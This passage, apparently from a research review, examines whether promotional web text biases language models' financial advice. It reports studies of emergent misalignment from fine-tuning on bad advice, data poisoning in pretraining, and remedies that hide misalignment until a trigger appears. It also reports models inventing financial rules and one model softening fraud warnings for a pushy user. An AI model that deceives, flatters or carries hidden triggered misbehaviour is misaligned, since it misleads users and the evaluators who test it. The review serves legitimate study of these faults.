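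Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before training and r′ is the rate after it. If a model deceives in 50% of tests before training and 70% after, Δ is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

Models trained on wrong financial advice gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions 18% of the time on average, close to the 17% for models trained on sycophantic answers. But on average, the sycophancy training shifted the separate behaviours more than twice as much as the financial advice did.

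The shift also varied by model. Averaged over all 13 datasets, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, though Qwen's figure may be low partly because its training method changed less of the network. In Gemma 4 31B, sycophancy shifted by only 0.011 while deception shifted by 0.425, so an auditor who tested only for sycophancy would have missed the change. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

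The subject of the training data may matter less than the task it shows. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built datasets on finance, medicine and sports, each with four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one task in one subject at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A model trained on reckless financial advice would be more likely to give bad medical advice than to write a misleading summary of a financial article.

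Affiliate pages often give advice, and an article on the best crypto to buy now could resemble the advice task. A press release about a token launch is less like what a user would ask of a chatbot. If this result also holds for pretraining, the type of promotion would matter as well as the amount.

Ordinary training data can dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on Turner and colleagues' three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half the training examples. Only one model, Qwen3 8B trained on the risky financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at 18% plus or minus 8 points, while Gemma 2 9B trained on the same advice did not.

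Diluting bad training data with good data doesn't always prevent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. They didn't test mixtures for finance. The toxic persona pattern became more active when as little as 5% of the examples were bad, before the models' answers changed, so testing only a model's answers could miss an early effect.

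### Reversing the damage

Emergent misalignment is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task restored alignment. If promotional text caused a similar general change during pretraining, ordinary post-training might remove much of it, even without examples about finance.

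Other methods try to stop the change during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training on bad examples with an added instruction that tells the model to be malicious. The model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction and misbehaves much less when the instruction is absent. The method mainly prevents broad misalignment, and the model still learns the narrow behaviour in the examples. This could leave the most important problem for financial honesty unsolved.

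*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a related idea before fine-tuning on risky advice. One version reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on questions like those in the training data and from 41% to 17% on others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in self-reports, in which a model describes itself, worked better than either inoculation or ordinary good examples.

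However, a reduction in misalignment on standard tests can be misleading. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide the bad behaviour until a prompt resembles the training data. In a small experiment cited there, Bejjani trained Llama 3.2 1B on risky financial advice. The inoculation instructions that best suppressed misalignment were also the most effective at bringing it back when they appeared in a later prompt. A financial chatbot might therefore pass a neutral test but give reckless advice to someone who writes like a speculator.

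Retraining on good examples also can't supply facts the model never learned, such as an exchange's hidden fees. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI behaviour didn't protect a model from later emergent misalignment.

### How do the doses compare with real promotion?

By the rough calculation given earlier, finance promotion makes up 0.37% to 0.47% of filtered web text. That is about four times the share of text added in the Zhang study and a little under half the share added in *Alignment Pretraining*. The table compares the experiments.

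| Experiment | Added text | Dose | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Product and fact comparisons | 0.1% of pretraining | Bias remained |
| Souly and colleagues | Trigger followed by gibberish | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of pretraining | Not tested for the pretraining triggers |
| Graf and colleagues | Praise for one brand over another | 0.001% to 0.1% of pretraining | Little remained in the largest models |
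| Tice and colleagues | AI behaving badly | About 1% of pretraining | Slightly less misalignment than without it |
| Tice and colleagues | AI behaving well | About 1% of pretraining | Much less misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong advice and insecure code | 25% to 100% of 6,000 fine-tuning examples | Broad misalignment, with the threshold depending on the data |

The overall share doesn't show how much text promotes any single product, because it is split among thousands of products. Reflection's Beam model, for example, would have been trained on about 35 billion tokens of finance promotion if the estimate applied to its data. If 10,000 products shared that equally, each would have about 3.5 million tokens. That is more than each comparison had in the Zhang study, and more than the 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model in the Graf study by 11 points before post-training.

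However, 3.5 million tokens is only about 0.00004% of Beam's 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text. The lowest share in the Graf study was more than 20 times higher. A typical promoted product could gain a measurable advantage in the base model if the effect depends on the amount of text, but if it depends on the share, the effect would probably be too small to detect.

Which rule applies should depend on how much independent text there is about the same coin. The amount of promotion would matter most for an obscure coin, because a larger web collection would add few independent pages about it. A page promoting Bitcoin would have less effect, because the collection would also include a huge volume of news, criticism and research about Bitcoin.

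Real promotion is also less uniform than planted text, so preferences for rival products may partly cancel out. Many pages hedge instead of saying that one product is better. Reporters and regulators contradict some of the claims, whereas the planted texts within each experiment agreed with one another. Most promotional pages aren't in chat format, and Graf and colleagues found that unlabelled text had almost no remaining effect on their larger models after post-training.

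These differences weaken the case for strong brand preferences, but they matter less for the shared message that the reader should buy something. The full 0.4% or so could reinforce that message, although part of it promotes insurance or payroll software. *Alignment Pretraining* is the closest test of how a similar share of text affects a general disposition. Text on bad behaviour, at about 1% of the training data, had little effect on the base model and no harmful effect after post-training unless it came late in training. This is weak evidence that promotion in the main web collection has a small effect, because a model might learn to recommend investments more easily than to deceive its developers.

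Nobody has tested this directly, even though a small experiment would need little computing time. A 6.9-billion-parameter run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but the largest model in the Graf study needed only about nine hours on four server nodes. Training two models of that size, one with finance promotion and one without, could at least show whether the base model changes.

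## Do models favour heavily promoted assets such as Bitcoin?

Some models favour heavily promoted assets such as Bitcoin when asked in a way that encourages it, but nobody has shown that promotion is the reason. Researchers ask finished models to choose between assets and count the choices, which measures a preference without showing where it came from.

Bitcoin is an awkward test case because exchanges and affiliates promote it heavily, but the large amount of independent writing about it should dilute their influence.

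### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's study

The boldest claim comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, which reports a test of 36 models. The test used 28 open-ended questions about money that named no currency. The researchers asked each model every question nine times, using three random seeds at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 9,072 answers.

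Bitcoin was the choice in 48.3% of them. Stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, came second. The results differed greatly by purpose:

| Purpose | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Government and bank money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Storing value over years | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Making payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
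| Settling debts | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| **All answers** | **48.3%** | **33.2%** | **8.9%** |

The overall figure depends on this mix of purposes, each of which supplied a quarter of the answers. Without the questions about storing value, Bitcoin's share falls to 38%, behind stablecoins at 42%. The 79.1% comes from only seven questions, repeated many times.

The institute also reports that about 91% of answers favoured "digitally-native money" over government money. That figure counts dollar stablecoins as digitally-native money. If they were grouped with government money instead, the combined share would be about 42%, not far below Bitcoin's.

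Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68% of the time on average, compared with 52% for DeepSeek's, 43% for Google's, 39% for xAI's and 26% for OpenAI's. The institute's results only partly support its conclusion that smarter models prefer Bitcoin more. It cites the rise from 41.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but on the same page it reports 76.6% for the later Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a flagship model, had the lowest rate in the study at 18.3%.

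The Bitcoin Policy Institute has an interest in the result. It calls itself nonpartisan, but it argues in its press release, *Study* (2026), that the findings point to growing demand for Bitcoin payment infrastructure. One of the four researchers previously led education and advocacy at BTC Inc. This background is a reason to look closely at the prompts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

A system prompt gave every model the role of an autonomous economic agent, roughly a program that handles money for itself. Such a program can hold a Bitcoin key but would struggle to open a bank account, so Bitcoin may be a reasonable choice for it. The same reasoning would not justify recommending Bitcoin to a person who already has a bank account.

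Promotion could still play a part. Crypto enthusiasts may write much of the text about AI agents and money, in which case the prompt could lead a model to imitate them. A simple check would be to tell the agent that it has a bank account and ask again.

### How much does the wording matter?

Wu (2026) tested the institute's claim in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*. Wu asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rank eight assets: cash, a bank deposit, a US Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the government), gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, a fund of large US shares, and residential property. The task was described in eight ways, and the order of the assets was shuffled each time. A rank of 1 is the best, and a random ranking would put Bitcoin at 4.5 on average.

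| Task | Bitcoin's mean rank | Answers with Bitcoin in the top three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2.2% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 24.7% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9.0% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 57.8% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 65.5% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77.3% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% |
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100.0% |

In Wu's trials, Bitcoin's rank changed by nearly five places depending on how the task was worded. It usually ranked in the bottom half as a store of value, whereas the institute's agents chose it for that purpose 79.1% of the time. The agent role may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different models and formats. However, Bitcoin ranked in the top three in every one of Wu's trials that used that role.

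In a smaller test of 11 models, Wu asked which assets were best to hold for ten years. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always ranked Bitcoin first, but the only alternatives were Ethereum, gold, Treasury bills and several forms of cash, with no shares or property. When asked which of two assets made more reliable money, all 11 models chose the Treasury bill over Bitcoin every time.

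These changes aren't necessarily a fault, because a good adviser would also recommend different assets for an emergency fund and a speculative investment. But they mean a single percentage can't describe a model's preference for Bitcoin.

### Is it the name or the description?

If models favoured names they had often seen praised, the name "Bitcoin" alone should raise an asset's ranking. Wu tested this with rankings of reliability as money, changing the assets' names and descriptions separately.

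Each prompt listed eight yes-or-no attributes for every asset: legal tender, government backing, high liquidity, a history of more than 50 years, no dependence on another party, scarce supply, decentralisation, and interest or other yield. Bitcoin had only scarce supply and decentralisation. The Treasury bill had government backing, high liquidity, a long history and yield. In some prompts, Wu swapped the attributes of these two assets. In others, Wu replaced the names of all eight assets with numbers. A final version gave Bitcoin's attributes to an asset called "Bitstone", an invented name that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

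The table averages the results for the nine models.

| Label | With Bitcoin's attributes | With the Treasury bill's attributes |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Bitcoin" | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| A number | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| "Bitstone" | 5.5 | Not tested |

An asset with Bitcoin's attributes ranked only about half a place higher under its real name than under a number or an invented name. Wu found that removing the names had opposite effects in different models and might have no effect on average. Years of repetition have apparently not given Bitcoin's name much of an advantage in these rankings.

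The attributes mattered more when the asset had no name. An anonymous asset rose from rank 5.4 to 3.2 when given the Treasury bill's attributes, whereas an asset called Bitcoin rose only from 4.9 to 4.5. The models seem either to have still used some of what they had learned about Bitcoin or to have discounted a description that was plainly false. With those attributes, the name Bitcoin lowered the asset's rank by more than one place, which counts against a simple effect of repeated praise.

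But the prompts in this test supplied the attributes, which is an important limit. Someone who asks a chatbot about Bitcoin usually supplies none, so the model has to recall them, and promotion may affect which ones it recalls. A seller is likely to stress scarce supply and independence from banks, while a regulator is more likely to mention volatility and fraud. The institute reports that models consistently cited Bitcoin's fixed supply, self-custody and independence from institutions. These points are accurate and also appear in neutral explanations, so they don't show that promotion influenced the models. Researchers could test for that influence by asking models to describe an asset, with no attributes in the prompt, and comparing the answers with promotional and independent pages.

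The task may also have been the wrong one for detecting promotion. Sellers mostly present Bitcoin as an investment, but Wu swapped the attributes only in rankings of reliable money. The eight attributes left out volatility and past returns, which matter a great deal to an investor.

### Changing a Bitcoin feature inside a model

Wu also used a sparse autoencoder to look for a feature representing Bitcoin in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Wu searched 16,384 features in one layer for any that responded to prompts about Bitcoin but not to prompts about other crypto, traditional finance or unrelated subjects. The one that stood out was active on all 45 new prompts about Bitcoin and weakly active on only 3 of 50 others.

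Each feature has a direction in the model's internal activity. To amplify or suppress the Bitcoin feature, Wu added a multiple of that direction while the model was running:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original activity, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength, set to 400 for amplification and −400 for suppression. The feature's peak on ordinary Bitcoin prompts averaged 381, so the amplification was realistic in size. Bitcoin initially won two of seven comparisons with other assets, but won all seven after amplification and none after suppression.

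The model then divided a budget among nine assets for 324 invented investors, who differed in risk tolerance, time horizon, goals, access to banks and exposure to inflation.

| Result | Unchanged | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean share in Bitcoin | 8.47% | 13.69% | 3.90% |
| Median share in Bitcoin | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Mean share in all crypto | 22.33% | 23.61% | 16.19% |
| Low-risk investors with over 15% in crypto | 31% | 43% | 8% |

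Amplification shifted share to Bitcoin mainly from other cryptocurrencies, since the total crypto share hardly changed. Fifty random features, used as controls, all had smaller effects on Bitcoin's share.

The unchanged model may concern users more. It put 22% of the average portfolio into crypto, and it gave almost a third of low-risk investors a crypto share above 15%. However, these figures include a stablecoin, and some of the investors faced hyperinflation or capital controls. Three of the nine options were crypto, so an even split would have put 33% there.

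The list of options probably mattered. When Wu asked the unchanged model for open-ended advice, none of its ten answers gave Bitcoin a substantive section. The answers were short, and longer ones might have included it. Even so, a model may put money into Bitcoin when it is listed as an option but never suggest it unprompted.

The internal result didn't hold equally well for other sizes of Gemma 3. Wu found a Bitcoin feature in all four sizes tested, but amplifying it in the 12B model had less than a tenth of the effect seen in the 27B model at the same setting. In the 12B model, the Bitcoin feature outperformed only 62% of random features. A model can therefore have a clear internal representation of Bitcoin that has little effect on its choices. Even in the 27B model, amplifying the feature made the model slightly less likely to choose Bitcoin when the question concerned investment or a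 crisis.

Wu cautions that changing a feature from outside doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary use. All the internal evidence comes from one family of models, and the tasks were simpler than advising a client in conversation. The experiment also can't show where the preference came from, because Gemma would have some representation of Bitcoin even if every page about Bitcoin in its training data were critical.

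### Leanings about shares

Studies of shares can separate a model's leanings from the evidence in front of it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models on 427 large US companies. They had another model invent equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each company's shares, and every argument predicted a price change of 5%. The tested model then had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times, with the arguments in a different order each time. Its preference score for a company was:

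π = |buy choices − sell choices| / 10

The score measures how consistently a model makes the same choice, so ten buys and ten sells both score 1. A model choosing between buying and selling at random would average about 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4 for both. Several models also leaned more strongly in some sectors than in others, but those sectors differed between models.

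Lee and colleagues attribute the size effect to large companies' popularity, which makes them appear more often in training text. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Promotion is only one of many reasons a company appears often, alongside news coverage, regulatory filings and ordinary customers' discussions.

The researchers also set arguments for momentum, meaning that recent winners will keep rising, against contrarian arguments that prices will reverse. All six models favoured the contrarian side, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Promotional content such as Guberti's advice to look for recent top performers would presumably push a model towards momentum instead.

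Models almost always reversed an earlier choice when every argument opposed it, but did so much less often when a minority of the arguments still supported it. In the momentum test, most models reversed fewer than 60% of their choices even when the predicted move was 15% in the opposing arguments and only 5% in the supporting ones. A slant learned in training might therefore persist when a chatbot reads mixed evidence on the web. Lee and colleagues note that a reasoning model might compare the numbers, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

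Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, repeated the balanced test with a score that shows direction:

π = (buy choices − sell choices) / (buy choices + sell choices)

Llama 4 Scout scored +0.62 and Qwen3 8B +0.58, so both chose to buy about four times in five. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored +0.10, and models from Google and Mistral scored almost exactly zero. If promotional web content biased every model towards buying, all five should show that bias. The exceptions weaken that explanation but don't rule it out, because some developers may have filtered their data differently or corrected the bias in post-training.

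Park and colleagues then found that they could move each model steadily between buying and selling by adding a constant to the value of a single neuron. In Qwen3, the neutral setting of this constant changed 30% of the decisions. Scores on seven general and financial tests changed by at most 1.6 percentage points across the five models.

The dial also affected how Qwen3 did research. When the model wrote search queries to explore a company's earnings call, setting the dial to neutral raised the proportion of queries for bad news by 88%. A bias toward buying can therefore affect which evidence a model finds as well as what it concludes. The dial adjusts a general willingness to buy, not a preference for particular assets. The researchers didn't investigate how training produced this willingness.

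### What do models put in a portfolio?

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the user's age and attitude to risk. They compared 270 portfolios with a low-cost global share fund. The chatbots put more than 93% of the money for shares into US companies, compared with 59% in the fund. They also chose more expensive funds and put over half the money into investments that the researchers classed as actively managed, including individual shares.

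One might expect stock-picking and higher fees from a model that had read a lot of sales copy. But the comparison fund charged only 0.07% a year, so most alternatives would have cost more. Someone investing in dollars is also likely to be American, and many American investors hold mostly US shares. Winder and colleagues suggest that the models inherited these biases from their training data, but didn't examine that data.

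Winder and colleagues also report "trend chasing", which seems to contradict the contrarian leanings that Lee and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the studies used different measures. Winder and colleagues counted money placed in heavily traded assets, whether or not their prices had risen, so their result may reflect how well known the assets were more than their recent gains. Most of their tests used models from around 2023, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced similar portfolios.

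*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, also found that portfolios favoured the investor's home market. The portfolios nevertheless suited investors' circumstances, and their risk-adjusted past performance matched that of a professionally managed benchmark. Their later study with Meiler, *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), covered 32 models, according to Wu. A large comparison like this can show how much advice varies between models, but it can't show that promotion causes the variation, because the models differ in much more than their training text.

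*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) describes a set of 567,000 test samples and reports that language models systematically prefer specific investment products. Advertisers would want roughly this result, but a model could acquire the same preferences from news coverage or a product's real popularity.

Limited evidence also suggests that models learn from popular financial writing in general. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* describes a test in 21 countries in which leading models gave nearly uniform portfolio advice that was closer to retail financial advice than to academic finance. Retail advice includes newspaper columns, books and guidance from consumer groups as well as affiliate pages.

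Winder and colleagues wrote their prompts themselves, but ordinary users may ask differently. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own prompts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated how people would fare if they followed the answers throughout their lives. Researchers could use the same method to test whether models favour a promoted product when ordinary users ask the questions, and to estimate what following that advice would cost over a lifetime.

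### Can missing news look like promotion?

The best evidence that gaps in training data can slant financial answers comes from forecasts for Chinese companies. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked the American model GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict the share prices and earnings of nearly 5,000 companies listed in China. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were higher than DeepSeek's by 12.5% of the average share price, and their errors were 12.3% larger.

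This optimism was strongest when US media had missed negative news that Chinese media had reported. When US media had missed positive news, GPT-4.1 tended to be the more pessimistic model. A general tendency to praise investments would not explain that reversal.

When Cao and colleagues then gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese-language news about each company, the difference in their forecasts disappeared. The models also didn't differ significantly on US companies, or on invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. The researchers conclude that GPT-4.1 probably lacked information about the Chinese companies, and was not following a built-in rule to favour them.

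The news worked better here than the opposing arguments did in Lee and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 had little information about many of these companies, whereas Lee and colleagues used famous ones. If so, a chatbot would correct its assessment of an obscure token more easily than its assessment of Bitcoin, provided it could find independent reporting.

A model that has read 50 promotional pages about an obscure token and no investigations may be optimistic because of the praise, because it has never seen the bad news, or both, and these causes would be hard to tell apart. News publishers that block crawlers could therefore make models more optimistic about some investments even if promoters publish nothing new. Blocking could also make models less optimistic if the missing articles were favourable.

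### Fame, past returns, post-training and wording

Bitcoin's fame alone could lead a model to favour it, even without promotion. A model can generate more detail about an asset that appears often in its training data, which makes choosing that asset easier to justify. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, suggest a related problem, survivorship bias. Companies that fail quietly tend to get less coverage than those that last, so a model may learn a rosier picture of investing than the full record supports. The same could apply to crypto, where Bitcoin has survived while thousands of other coins have failed.

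Past returns are another obvious cause. Bitcoin's price has risen enormously since its early years, and any honest history would include that. A model that ranks it third of eight for investment return may have learned to do so from price records and news. It would be a mistake to assume that such gains will continue. Promoters encourage that assumption, but it did not originate with them.

Post-training could explain much of the difference between developers. All of the developers draw heavily on the public web, so promotional content there can't easily explain a 42-percentage-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Wu suggests shared training or feedback as one plausible reason two Claude models behaved alike. Kong and colleagues point out that training often rewards confident answers over admissions of doubt, which could turn a slight preference into a firm recommendation.

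Wording has the clearest measured effect, moving Bitcoin's average rank from 6.11 to 1.20 without any change to the models. Zheng found in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* that context with no bearing on an investment's payoff made AI advice unstable.

These causes are hard to separate for Bitcoin because it is famous, has risen greatly in price and is heavily promoted. A presale token would be a better test because it has no trading history, is little known, and may have been written about almost entirely by its promoters. An auditor could turn off live search and ask a model to compare such a token with an invented one that has the same attributes. A consistent preference for the real token would be stronger evidence of promotion's influence than another ranking of Bitcoin.

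## Are models overconfident, flattering or one-sided about money?

A model that favours no particular asset can still mislead people about money by sounding too sure of its forecasts, agreeing with whatever a user already believes, or describing an investment's benefits and leaving out the costs. Researchers have found all three faults in financial answers, though several models resist pressure from keen investors well. Promotional web content is seldom the best explanation, because similar faults appear on subjects that nobody advertises.

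### Scoring a model's confidence

The Brier score compares the probabilities a model states with what actually happens. For N claims, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

Here c is the model's stated confidence in a claim, and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Take a model that makes ten claims about money at 90% confidence, six of which are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.33. If the model had stated 60% confidence in the same ten claims, it would have scored 0.24. When a model gives every claim the same confidence c, and a fraction q of the claims are true, the score splits into two parts:

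Brier score = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The q(1 − q) term is 0.24 at either confidence level. The other term, the penalty for misjudging how often the claims are true, is 0.09 at 90% confidence and zero at 60%.

Researchers also use the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the example, the error is 0.30 when the model states 90% confidence and zero when it states 60%. But a low error doesn't make the confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect result by always stating its overall accuracy. Right and wrong answers then have the same confidence, so a user can't use it to tell which six of the ten claims to trust.

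The Brier score and calibration error don't show whether a model leans toward buying. For example, suppose two models each estimate the chance that a coin's price will rise within a month, on 100 questions where half the prices do rise. An optimistic model assigns 90% every time. An erratic model assigns 90% to half the questions and 10% to the rest, at random. Both have a Brier score of about 0.41 and a calibration error of about 0.40, but the signed average of c − z is +0.40 for the optimistic model and about zero for the erratic one. Promotional content should push models toward the optimistic pattern, so a test of its influence needs the signed average too.

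### Are financial forecasts overconfident?

Most forecasting tests mix finance with other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on yes-or-no events. All the models were overconfident, but by very different amounts. The calibration error was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, though their accuracy was similar. About 40% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower score, by about 6%.

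*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results. All five models in its main comparison were better calibrated than the betting market's own prices, and their Brier scores were similar to the market's 0.187. Yet betting on their forecasts would have lost money on average, even with GPT-5, which had the best return, and most models returned less than 90 cents per dollar. A chatbot can therefore give reasonable odds on an event without having found a good investment, since the price may already reflect those odds.

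These tests may disagree partly because the models had access to different information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which single models without live search scored close to chance, while systems that retrieved news were nearly as well calibrated as human crowds.

Finance may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) suggests that predicting economic and financial outcomes may require a better theory of the world, or that these outcomes may be random in the short term. In the same tests, GPT-4.1's forecasts were well calibrated up to about 70% confidence, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that level. One Qwen model was almost certain about events that happened half the time.

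The wording of the prompt could reverse the error. When the researchers asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time. The models' weights were the same for both prompts, so their training data can't fully explain either result.

Models are also overconfident about subjects that have little to do with selling. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for rough numerical estimates with ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it only 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that models neglect unlikely extreme values, which in finance would include crashes. ffrench-Constant (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on subjects such as spatial reasoning and precise arithmetic, and included some questions with no knowable answer. The most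 accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than they would have by guessing and reporting that they were guessing.

Post-training probably contributes to this general overconfidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. On multiple-choice questions, post-training increased the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives. Promotion could still add to overconfidence about particular coins. Detecting that would require comparing a model's errors on similar questions about promoted and unpromoted assets.

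### What does "57% wrong" mean?

In September 2026, several outlets reported that AI models get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) names five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Gemini), but Saturn tested 18 models. It asked each model 121 questions five times, which makes 10,890 answers if none were missing.

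*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn counted an answer as correct only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under this demanding standard, a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of six required points right would pass only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

Randall gives the share of failures in each of four categories. Multiplying each share by 57% gives a rough estimate of how common that problem was among all answers.

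| Problem | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other errors | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half the failures were therefore incomplete answers. Some of these could be harmless, but leaving out a tax deadline can cost as much as getting it wrong. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), reports two worse examples from the Financial Times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a wrong explanation of a pension tax rule that could have cost a user £17,500. Asked about student loans, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying when they move abroad.

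The study measured accuracy but not calibration, because it didn't ask the models for probabilities. But Randall reports that the wrong answers had the same authoritative tone as the right ones, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them. A model that stated its confidence honestly would have given its answers, on average, a 43% chance of meeting Saturn's standard.

Promotional content is an unlikely cause of most of these errors. The questions covered subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, and the hardest ones combined several tax rules with exact figures. Models failed 88% of those hard questions and 46% of the easiest ones, which required no calculation. Anthropic's free Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82% of the time, while its paid Claude Opus 5 with reasoning failed 39%. Anthropic presumably trained both on much the same web data, so differences in size and reasoning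 are more likely to explain the gap than exposure to advertising.

Saturn had a reason to choose a strict standard, because it serves more than 750 advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for clients. But someone using an answer to fill in a tax return would also want a strict standard.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which ordinary adults wrote their own prompts, compared chatbots' advice with an economic model of people's working lives and had more favourable results. According to MIT Sloan, the chatbots gave broadly sound advice to save while working, hold diversified share funds and reduce share holdings after 45. They were weaker at adjusting to shocks such as unemployment. These results are compatible with Saturn's, because a chatbot can recommend a sensible savings plan and still get a pension limit wrong.

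### Do models flatter keen investors?

If models tell investors what they want to hear, their warnings should weaken when a user is already excited about a scam. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested this with seven models and 12 investments, ranging from index funds to obvious frauds. The user asked neutrally for an assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. A judge scored the strength of each warning from 0 to 5.

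Users' enthusiasm didn't weaken the models' warnings. Fraudulent schemes received an average score of 4.64 when the user was enthusiastic and 4.57 when the user was neutral. No model endorsed a fraud in its first reply, whereas 13% to 14% of the people Powdthavee asked to act as advisers endorsed one.

The user then pushed back in one of five ways, such as pointing to what other investors were doing, which resembles a fear of missing out, or saying they were already committed. The change in the warnings depended heavily on the model and hardly at all on the type of pressure. GPT-4o mini's average warning fell by 2.33 points, Llama's by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Models completely reversed their position in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

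Counting only reversals would have missed GPT-4o mini's problem. In one example, it dropped its warning and gave the user a checklist for going ahead. It never said the scheme was safe, but the user would probably have come away less worried.

Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override a model's tendency to please users when the signs of fraud are clear. Pretraining could also help, because regulators, journalists and victims have written a lot about schemes that promise high returns without risk. An obscure presale token may have attracted no such criticism. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models would resist an excited user when the investment is legal, speculative and known mainly from its own promotion.

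Gemini may have warned too weakly about less obvious risks. Its average warning for medium-risk investments, such as a peer-to-peer lending platform, was only 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude. The models could also be too cautious. They endorsed low-risk investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, only 44% of the time, while the human advisers did so 78% of the time. If the models had learned a general tendency to recommend buying, they should have endorsed index funds more often, though safety training could have hidden that tendency.

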